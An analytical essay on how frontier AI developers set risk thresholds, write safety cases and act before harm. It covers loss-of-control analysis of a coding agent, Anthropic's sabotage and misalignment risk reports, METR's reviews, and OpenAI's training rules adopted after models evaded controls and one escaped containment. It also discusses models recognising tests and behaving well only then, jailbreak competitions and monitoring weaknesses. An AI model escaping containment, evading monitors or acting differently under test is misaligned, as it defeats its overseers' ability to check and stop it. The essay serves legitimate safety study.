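After estimating a risk, engineers compare it with a risk acceptance criterion. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

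Frontier developers have nothing similar. Stelling and colleagues found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Meta scored 22 percent for defining its tolerance, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a number of deaths but no probability that the company would accept. Google DeepMind attached no acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, saying they were exploratory.

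The lack of probabilities is not a serious fault by itself. The American military standard does not rely on failure rates for software, and nobody has the accident records needed to calculate a failure rate for a frontier model. But the graders would have accepted a risk tolerance stated in words, such as a scenario that the company was determined to prevent, and Meta earned most of its marks by providing one.

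Their finding that no company gave a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse seems too harsh, because xAI's one-in-twenty limit on answering forbidden requests is measurable. Perhaps they counted it as a measurement of the model rather than of its safeguards. In any case, the limit applies to how a model behaves in a test and doesn't show how much harm that failure rate would allow.

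Many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be an earlier model, a competitor's model, or what people could do without AI. European transport regulators use a similar rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each company compares its model with the latest from its competitors, the total risk can keep growing without any single release appearing to add much. Unlike a fixed criterion, OpenAI's provision for adjusting its safeguards after a competitor's release has this weakness, despite the conditions attached.

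### What else contributes to a hazard

Most frameworks focus less on what a model can access, how a company has set it up, and the people who work with it. Ziosi and colleagues classify this as an implementation shortcoming, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but have not done it.

A framework can include these other contributors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) assesses a model's abilities together with its deployment environment, the people who might misuse it, and the resilience of society. Staff at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI wrote it for models that anybody can download. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, so the same ability is more likely to lead to harm than in a model that stays on the company's servers. The framework therefore concludes that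 tests for open models should trigger action at a lower level of ability.

Besides misuse by outsiders, the AI agents that a developer's own staff use to write code also pose a danger, because they can sometimes change the systems that are supposed to constrain them. The other contributors to this danger are mostly inside the company, which makes them easier to study.

### A coding agent in a generic laboratory

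Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent at an imaginary frontier laboratory. They based the laboratory on developers' frameworks, risk reports and other public documents, and on Californian and European law. They assumed it already had sensible safeguards: sandboxes for some agents, automated monitoring, security for the model itself, and human review of code before it entered the company's codebase. They asked how people could still lose control of the agent, which they defined as becoming unable to limit, check, reverse or stop its changes in time to prevent serious harm.

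Their main method was STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. After naming the losses and hazards, analysts draw a diagram showing who or what gives instructions, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

- nobody gives it;
- somebody gives it when they should not;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
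- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they work out how each of these mistakes could come about.

The diagram for the imaginary laboratory had three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent. One of the eight hazards the researchers identified was that the laboratory's safeguards might not match the abilities or autonomy of the model it was using. From this hazard they derived the requirement that the safeguards must always be adequate for the model. If the safeguards fall short, the laboratory must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

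Next they considered the instructions, including the safety team's order to shut down an agent. When they asked about timing, they found that the order might come after the agent had already produced something harmful. They suggested several reasons for the delay. The team might see the need to act but have to wait for the company's decision procedure. The warning might get stuck in a queue, or the team might miss it among many routine messages. Even a prompt order might arrive after another automated system had picked up the harmful output. In the first three cases, every component could be working as its designers intended.

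A dangerous-capability test would help with this hazard by showing how capable the agent was, but it would not show how long a shutdown takes. The laboratory could find that out by setting off an alarm in an unannounced drill and timing the response. The analysis also leads to design changes. For another hazard, an agent that works faster than its overseers can react, the researchers' requirements include slowing the agent down or holding back its output until its overseers catch up. Although an agent can do a lot in half an hour, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms limits one of the delays.

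Carlucci and colleagues also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which looks for gaps in a description of how a system is meant to operate. Developers do not publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from public sources and found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. The sources covered monitoring and access controls at length, but were much vaguer about who keeps the underlying policies up to date, who assesses catastrophic risk from a model's use inside the company, and who can pause or restrict a model. They described an executive who could approve temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody with equivalent power to reduce that use. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may have people in all these roles without saying so publicly.

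Their third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), starts from the fact that people never do a job in exactly the same way twice. Analysts ask whether ordinary variations, each acceptable alone, could combine to cause harm. Four patterns emerged:

- **Drift.** Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same amount of time. Several safeguards weaken together.
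- **A sudden change of model.** The laboratory installs a more capable agent overnight, while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- **A codebase full of the agent's work.** The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which people and monitors judge its later work.
- **Persuasive explanations.** A reviewer reads the agent's account of its code, then checks whether the code fits the account instead of judging it independently.

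The change of model matters especially for capability thresholds. A developer could test the new model thoroughly and measure its abilities correctly, but still have monitors calibrated for the previous one.

Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of a model's abilities or behaviour would reveal none of these findings. That is almost true by definition, since the findings concern arrangements around the model. Their importance is unclear, because the researchers did not rank them by likelihood or severity and had no internal data to check whether any of them happens in practice. They used a language model to generate about 250 ways instructions could go wrong, checked them, and had another instance sort them into some 30 types. Different analysts would probably have produced a different list. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it is poorly suited to analysing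 an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

The study's findings are therefore candidates for a real laboratory to investigate. They do show that outsiders could name specific, checkable causes of harm using only public documents. A developer could do the same with far better information. Mylius mentions a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

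### Where the usual safeguards rank

The order of precedence is a way to judge the safeguards that developers add when a model crosses a threshold. The table uses the five levels in the current military standard, and assigning AI safeguards to them takes some judgement.

| Order of precedence | AI safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by design | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data; building an agent's workplace with no route to the internet | Often removes useful abilities too |
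| Reduce the risk by design | Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs; refusal training; unlearning, which suppresses an ability after training | Attackers can often undo changes to the model |
| Add engineered devices | Classifiers that block requests; sandboxes; automatic limits on an agent's actions | They can fail, or fall behind new models and attacks |
| Provide warnings | Monitoring that alerts staff | Somebody has to respond in time |
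| Rely on procedures and training | Usage policies, code review, vetting of customers, incident response | People make mistakes and come under pressure |

Refusal training is the hardest to classify. It alters the model, as a design change would, but leaves the dangerous ability in place. Unlearning has a similar weakness, because users can bring a suppressed ability back through clever prompts or further training, so neither method counts as making a model safe by design. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which people carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

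Filtering the training data comes closest to eliminating a hazard. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that it can durably prevent a model from acquiring knowledge of complex subjects such as science and engineering, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. This makes it more promising against biological weapons, which require specialised knowledge, than against many everyday harms. It is less suited to cybersecurity, because defenders need to find the same software flaws as attackers do, and a model without knowledge of those flaws would be safer but much less useful.

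The order of precedence allows for such trade-offs. Under the standard, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, engineers should eliminate a hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk as far as they can "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". A developer can therefore leave hacking ability in a model without breaking the rule, but it would break the rule if it went straight to classifiers and monitoring without considering whether a different design could remove the hazard.

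Apart from refusal training, most of the safeguards that developers attach to their thresholds are in the lower three rows, because developers apply them after they have trained a model and found that it is over a threshold. Leaving something out of the training data at that point would mean starting again. The remaining options are mostly devices, warnings and procedures, as they are for a safety team that arrives after the main design decisions.

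These safeguards may still be good enough, but somebody has to show it. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had shown that its protections against misuse would meet its own stated requirements. Six companies shared the highest score on this, 25 percent, mostly for promising to test the protections or reassess the model with them in place. Amazon got 50 percent for its security measures, some of which it verifies with formal methods, which are mathematical checks that a system meets its specification.

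### The analysis behind a threshold

Developers can reply that a threshold is only the conclusion of a much longer analysis. OpenAI, for example, bases its thresholds on threat models, and outsiders who read one sentence about bottlenecks in cyberattacks do not see the discussions that produced it. OpenAI also refers to internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes pathways to harm, so it contains more of the reasoning than a threshold does.

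Companies have good reasons to keep some of this work private. A detailed account of how a model could help somebody make a pathogen might serve as instructions, and a list of the gaps in a company's monitoring would help an attacker or a model trying to evade it. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may have underrated companies with strong internal practices, but argue that companies should publish their commitments anyway because the frameworks are supposed to make them accountable. That is a reasonable view of what frameworks are for, but whether a developer publishes its commitments does not show whether it has analysed its hazards.

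The reply is most convincing for biological weapons and cyberattack, where the thresholds describe particular obstacles that a model might remove. It is weaker for dangers that arise from a model's surroundings. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published with the 2025 version of the framework, said that the company was still working on threat models for several abilities, including undermining safeguards and deliberately doing badly in tests, so by its own account its unpublished work on those dangers was unfinished at that point.

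An auditor with access to a developer's files could test the reply. The threat models should predate the thresholds supposedly derived from them, and each threshold should correspond to a particular path to harm. The files should also list causes outside the model, such as excessive permissions or a slow shutdown, with a safeguard and a test for each. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the analysis led engineers to change a design before any test or incident forced them to.

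The auditor could also check how much the developer had missed. An independent team would apply STPA, or another systematic method, to one of the company's systems without seeing the company's own analysis, then compare the findings. The company's thresholds would be summaries of a hazard analysis if it had already recorded most of what the team found, but not if its files contained little besides abilities and test scores. This check need not make confidential information public. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures on how well their controls are working and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

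## Are safety cases for frontier models made at design time?

A safety case should give the reasoning behind a capability threshold, which states only the conclusion of an analysis. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers begin writing the safety case while designing the system. Frontier developers have mostly written comparable documents after training a model and, in several cases, after releasing it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would move this work into training, though not to the start of training.

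### How a safety case works

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) explains that industries such as energy and transport used to demonstrate safety by following rules for the design of each product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage a company to examine its own system thoroughly. With a safety case, the company itself has to argue that its system is safe, and reviewers assume that it is unsafe until they are convinced.

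In a safety case for a twin-engine airliner, one claim might be that hitting birds will not stop the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. The operating context might cover birds up to a certain weight and airports that keep their runways clear of them. Here is a very short, invented version of the argument and its evidence:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If a bird breaks a fan blade, the engine's casing holds the pieces, so they cannot hit the fuel tanks or the cabin | Engineers fire a bird into a running engine and, in another test, break a blade on purpose |
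| The crew can climb and land with one engine | Test flights with one engine shut down |
| **Weakest link:** birds will not disable both engines at once | Records of bird strikes on other aircraft |

The engineers tested this aircraft for the first two steps, but for the last step they used evidence from other aircraft on other routes. Testing one engine at a time cannot supply the missing evidence, because a flock of birds can hit both engines. In 2009 geese hit both engines of an airliner over New York, and the pilots had to land it in the Hudson River.

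If the engineers write the case while the engine is still a drawing, most of the evidence column is empty, and they can see what they have yet to design and test. They might design each engine to keep producing some thrust after swallowing several birds. Once the airliner is finished, their easiest options are to look for more reassuring records or to narrow the operating context, perhaps by avoiding airports near wetlands.

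Engineers then keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service or, for a nuclear plant, through decommissioning. They use the term "paper safety" for a case written merely to approve a decision. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that, although most practitioners think safety cases work, there is little empirical evidence that they do. They also cite critics, including Leveson, who worry that a safety case can give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review.

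### The 2024 proposal

Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that frontier developers write a safety case before each major decision about a model. An independent reviewer would check it before it went to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. The developer would have to show that it had followed its own safety framework and also justify the framework, for example by explaining why a model below every capability threshold is safe enough to release.

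One sketch of a safety case covered a hypothetical model that anyone with a free online account could use. The claim was that the model had less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. In this inability argument, experts would identify the abilities a model would need to cause such a disaster, and tests would show that this model lacked them. The sketch allowed for a year of improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. Once the model exceeded that margin, the developer would have to write a new case.

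The sketch includes the sort of numerical limit on risk that frontier developers have not adopted, and it also shows why they might hesitate to adopt one. Its weakest step is the inference from test results to a yearly probability of disaster. When a model fails a test, evaluators learn only that they did not find an ability, and no number of such results can establish that probability. Experience alone would take too long to show that the limit was met, since a company would have to run the model for about 30 million years without a disaster to be 95 percent confident. Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch only to illustrate the form of a safety case, and said they did not claim that such a case would be sound.

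An inability argument also fails once a model can cause the harm. For such models, Buhl and colleagues suggested arguing instead that the safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. They admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide reliable assurance for much more dangerous systems.

### The safety engineers' objections

By 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both referred to safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute had a research programme on them. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York then examined this work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They support safety cases for AI, but object that AI researchers cite the success of safety cases in other industries while leaving out much of what those industries do. If so, that success is no longer a reason to expect safety cases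 to work for AI.

One objection concerns how AI researchers define hazards. An influential early proposal covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins, Habli and Morgan ask whether a slightly wrong goal learned by a model becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches a billion dollars, and who decides. In a laundry, excess pressure is a hazard whether a burst would injure one person or kill twenty, and engineers rate the severity afterwards. A severity threshold is a sensible way to decide which hazards deserve the most work, but it should not limit the search for them, because a fault that does minor damage in today's model may do much more in a later one.

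Feakins, Habli and Morgan object to the timing of most AI safety case proposals, which describe an argument that a developer makes once a model exists, to show that it is safe to release. They contrast this with aerospace, where testing is one step among many and an engine is safe because of decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For an AI model, steps before testing might include changing the training data to limit what it learns about weapons. Managers might also ask, before anyone builds a new kind of model, whether its reasoning would be harder for people to read.

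Feakins, Habli and Morgan also found a gap in the arguments themselves. One published sketch placed test results directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Another proposal treated a company's organisation and training culture as relevant mainly to less capable systems. The three researchers think the opposite is at least as plausible, since the people running a very capable and poorly understood system have more opportunity to make a disastrous mistake.

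The critique is partly about emphasis, since Buhl and colleagues did say that some industries write safety cases before development and that a case could inform a decision to begin training. The York researchers' own example also shows how hard it is to remove a hazard through design. They consider a model that might help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon, and say that developers cannot completely remove the relevant knowledge because there is too much training data. They then turn to training the model to refuse, and to reason about safety rules before answering, which are the later remedies they accuse others of relying on. Early evidence that filtering training data can durably keep scientific knowledge out of a model suggests that they moved on too quickly.

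Their answer to the problem of unlimited harm is not fully convincing either. If a model has even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, multiplying probability by severity gives an enormous number. They recommend the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the possible loss is unlimited, it is hard to see what cost would be disproportionate.

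### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has come closest to publishing safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. The report was described as practice for duties that might apply in future. It covered models that Anthropic had already deployed by that summer, so it could not have shaped those models or been the basis for releasing them.

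Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, bases its argument on the company's experience with earlier models, its tests of the new model's alignment, and the model's inability to undermine those tests. Anthropic also issued its first general Risk Report that month and said it expected to publish one every three to six months. These reports cover more than the system cards it publishes with each new model.

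METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its review of the sabotage report dated 11 February on 12 March. By then, Anthropic had sent METR a revised version, which METR expected to resemble the final public text. The review process was therefore improving the written argument, but there is no sign that it changed the model.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also needed correcting. Anthropic published it on 7 April and clarified three days later that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The difference is substantial in a safety case, because someone who reads that a monitor withstood attack may rely on parts that nobody attacked.

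The August Risk Report has the most developed argument. One of its claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, in which a model would pursue harmful aims in nearly every setting, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims:

- Its experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
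- The particular training processes behind the current models were somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- The results of its alignment assessment make it unlikely.

Each of the four is more cautious than the conclusion. Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent, which is the same difficulty as with the two engines. Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, and behave well during them, the record of earlier models and the assessment of the current ones could both mislead in the same way.

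The claim about training processes is the part of the argument closest to design, but Anthropic uses it to judge models it has already trained. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz lists several lapses that the company, to its credit, disclosed in August, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production training run and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's engineers can use such findings to improve the next model, but the findings come too late to affect how the models in the report were trained.

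The August report also contains a review, written by Anthropic's own model Claude, of the misalignment argument. This review may help catch mistakes, but it cannot count as independent because the argument is about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

### METR's reviews

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but it based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. It also judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than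 the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report.

Of the three arguments that Buhl and colleagues described, METR relied most on inability. Anthropic did not design that protection, and it is likely to weaken as the company trains more capable models. Safety cases will then have to rely more on the arguments about alignment and safeguards, which METR found inadequate.

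Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or block publication. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

METR published its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. The review concerns the danger that AI systems might take over research and development. METR had more access this time, and received a private version of the report and extensive other information. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the warning was late, even though the models were not yet dangerous.

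An earlier review shows that an argument can be weak even when its conclusion is right. In February, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, basing this partly on a survey of how people used its models. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before automating all of it.

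METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and no one had publicly reported that it had automated one of those fields. At least the second piece of evidence came from releasing the model and seeing that nothing went wrong, which is how early test pilots gathered evidence.

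Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the October review, but it commented before publication, and METR made minor changes as a result, mostly to wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a broader defence that month in reply to another critic, Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei listed the company's extensive reports among the costly things it had done for safety, and defended changes to its policies as necessary for flexibility. The reports are fair evidence of openness, since METR could criticise the argument in such detail only because Anthropic had written it down, but they do not answer the criticism that the argument is too weak.

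There are also good reasons to publish reports on a regular schedule instead of tying them to a model's development. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that assessing a whole company periodically looked much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model when it goes public. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic's August report includes notes on unreleased models and describes a review that comes before internal use. A periodic report is like a regular inspection of a working nuclear plant, which is valuable but does not replace the safety case that engineers make before building the plant.

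The August report, like earlier ones, therefore justified decisions that Anthropic had mostly already made. The review before internal use may have authorised that use, but it was a separate process that the report only describes.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that it could easily make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of ability. The guidelines followed several incidents in which OpenAI's models had evaded its controls, including an escape eight days earlier that led the company to pause training (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*). When OpenAI disclosed six other incidents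 that month, one of its research leads said that its models had improved faster than it expected, but that it could also change some things internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

The guidelines describe what a developer should put in a safety case for reinforcement learning. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the technical requirements:

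- **Training.** People and automated tools check the training data. AI agents look for flawed exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and repair them. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Engineers secure both the sandboxes and the research systems that run them, and testers keep attacking them to find weaknesses. The company stores records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
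- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

The automatic pause improves on OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, which relied on staff to stop the activity. It replaces a procedure with an engineered device, which ranks higher in the order of precedence.

The requirements for staff also address the risk that a safety case shows a run to be safe only on paper. According to 卜, someone from another team has to write a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate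 the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, it has to investigate the cause and publish its findings.

A model's escape prompted these rules, as the loss of the *Thresher* prompted SUBSAFE, but they go far beyond closing the gap that model used. If OpenAI follows them, they could shape a model's design, because repairing a flawed exercise changes what a model learns. In September, however, they were a specification for future safety cases, not a safety case for any particular model. OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

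The guidelines give auditors enough access to check whether a safety case is valid, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In the nuclear industry, an outside regulator can refuse permission to operate a plant. Shortly after the guidelines appeared, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had left and called for AI companies to run like nuclear plants.

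Three days before OpenAI published the guidelines, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing was premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can clearly verify or refute. Anthropic's August report is structured, but an auditor would struggle to refute the claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". It would be easier to test whether OpenAI meets its time limit for answering an alert, once the company states that limit.

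The guidelines still begin partway through a model's development, because reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge from text. A safety case begun at that point can influence how the model learns to act and what it can access. To influence what the model knows, the developer would have to begin the case before pre-training, when it chooses the training data.

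## When have developers acted before any harm was observed?

A developer may act before harm is observed even if it writes its safety arguments late. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made five decisions to add safeguards to a model, restrict it or cancel its release before anyone had reported serious harm from it. These decisions are the strongest evidence that developers anticipate hazards.

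| Model | Rule | Finding | Response | Release | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 | May 2025: Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards | Classifiers against help with biological weapons; tighter security | May 2025 | Extra computing power, security staff, harmless requests blocked |
| ChatGPT agent | Preparedness Framework, December 2023, revised April 2025 | July 2025: no definitive evidence of High ability in biology, but OpenAI treated it as High | Refusal training, monitoring of all use, account bans | 17 July 2025 | Harmless biology requests blocked |
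| Claude Mythos Preview | None that required a restriction | Early 2026: the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major software | Access for about 50 partners | 7 April 2026, to partners only | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations, lost sales |
| GPT-6 Astra | Preparedness Framework, as above | 7 August 2026: OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity; confirmed on 1 September | Isolation, monitoring, new training, limited access to hacking abilities | 3 September 2026 | A few weeks' delay, legitimate work blocked |
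| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own bar for safety | September 2026: the model fell short of the bar | Cancelled release | None | A launch planned for October |

### Acting without proof

A developer can wait for proof, keeping its ordinary safeguards until tests show that a model is over a threshold, or it can take the precaution of applying stronger safeguards until tests show that the model is under it. These policies lead to different decisions only when the tests are inconclusive, which happens more often as models improve because a model close to a threshold takes longer to classify. Conclusive proof may also be impossible to get safely, since proving that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon might require letting a novice make one.

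Safeguards can be worth their cost even when a model is unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability with probability *p*, in which case releasing it without extra safeguards would cause an expected loss *L*. Safeguards that cost *c* and prevent a share *e* of that loss are worth having if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *c*. With invented figures of $20 million for *c*, $10 billion for *L* and one half for *e*, the developer should act once *p* exceeds 0.4 percent, rather than wait for proof, which would require *p* to be close to 100 percent.

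Nobody knows the real numbers, but a biological attack would cost so much more than a set of classifiers that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. The conclusion is less certain for cybersecurity, because the same safeguards also stop defenders from finding and fixing flaws, so *c* includes the attacks those defenders would have prevented.

No test can reduce the probability that a model has an ability to zero, so a developer that acts whenever it "cannot rule out" the ability must still decide how small a probability it will ignore. If it hasn't written that threshold down, whoever reads the results has to judge. Google DeepMind's framework partly addresses this by having evaluators look for early warnings some way below each critical capability level, which gives the company time to prepare.

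### Claude Opus 4

By 2025 Anthropic's policy required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 was well below this threshold but had improved somewhat on harmless tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. After releasing that model, Anthropic decided to put the ASL-3 safeguards on its next frontier model even if the company had not yet established that the model needed them.

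The decision therefore came before both the test results and any harm. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, the model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. At about the same time, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the ASL-3 safeguards because that model's improvement was more modest.

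Anthropic's analysis of what could cause harm shaped its safeguards. Biosecurity specialists told the company that making a biological weapon takes a long time and often fails, and that people usually get stuck on at least one step. An attacker would therefore need a model's help repeatedly and would gain little from a single dangerous answer. Anthropic decided to focus on universal jailbreaks, which reliably bypass a model's restrictions whatever the question. It gave less attention to jailbreaks that extract a single fact or make the model much less competent.

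The main safeguard was a set of classifiers. Anthropic's staff described three kinds of request: forbidden, permissible but close to dangerous, and plainly harmless. They used a language model to generate examples of each kind, then trained the classifiers on those examples to monitor conversations and block forbidden requests. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic put these classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 and offered outsiders rewards for finding universal jailbreaks. They found a few that might have worked, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses.

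Testing the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 was like testing a relief valve at low pressure. If they had failed, an attacker would have gained access to a model that was not dangerous enough to need them. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a safeguard that existed before the danger.

The safeguards were incomplete, however. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, but described one of the most distinctive, a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems, as preliminary. The standard did not cover some potential thieves, including sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. Anthropic had decided in advance that testers must show that attackers were "highly unlikely" to get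 consistent help, but it noted in a footnote that the standard did not try to specify how long they should test or what would count as a pass.

The finding also did not change the model itself. Opus 4 kept its dangerous knowledge, and the classifier attached to it was removable. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online post by critics, asked how treating a model as ASL-3 differs from finding that it is. Users see no difference, since the same requests get blocked, but the difference matters considerably to Anthropic because a provisional classification leaves it free to reverse the decision.

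Anthropic described the extra computing power as moderate and accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests. It also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related jobs, near the low end of the 5 to 10 percent that the standard anticipated. Anthropic would have needed many of these employees even without the standard.

### ChatGPT agent and biological weapons

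On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected forthcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology, at which they could give novices meaningful help to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejects the idea that it is "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The company combined this planning with learning from deployment. Like Anthropic, it had already put early versions of its safeguards on models that did not yet need them, including o3. It used the experience to correct technical faults and problems in its human review.

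A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, and treated it as High. The test results, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), were mixed:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent failed too.
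- Seven experts found that it could compress days of research into minutes, but that it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.
- People with scientific training outside biology took quizzes on making two biological agents. On abrin, a plant poison, they averaged 45 percent with ordinary internet searches and 51 percent with ChatGPT agent. On anthrax they averaged 38 and 37 percent.

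The quiz study was large enough to detect a big effect and found none, but it could easily have missed a small one. An hour of written questions is also a poor substitute for months in a laboratory. A developer that required proof would have classified the agent as below High on these results. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model over it. Judging each model only by its marginal risk would miss this cumulative effect.

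OpenAI's preparation also resembled the search for causes in a hazard analysis. Its staff and outside experts traced how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and listed dozens of techniques for the different stages. They identified the steps that were essential to an attack, common to several kinds of attacker, and most helped by AI. Then they considered how someone might evade OpenAI's protections at those steps, for instance by spreading requests across several accounts. They found that the High threshold did not cover the danger of AI helping people who were already experts, and OpenAI also added protections against that before the launch.

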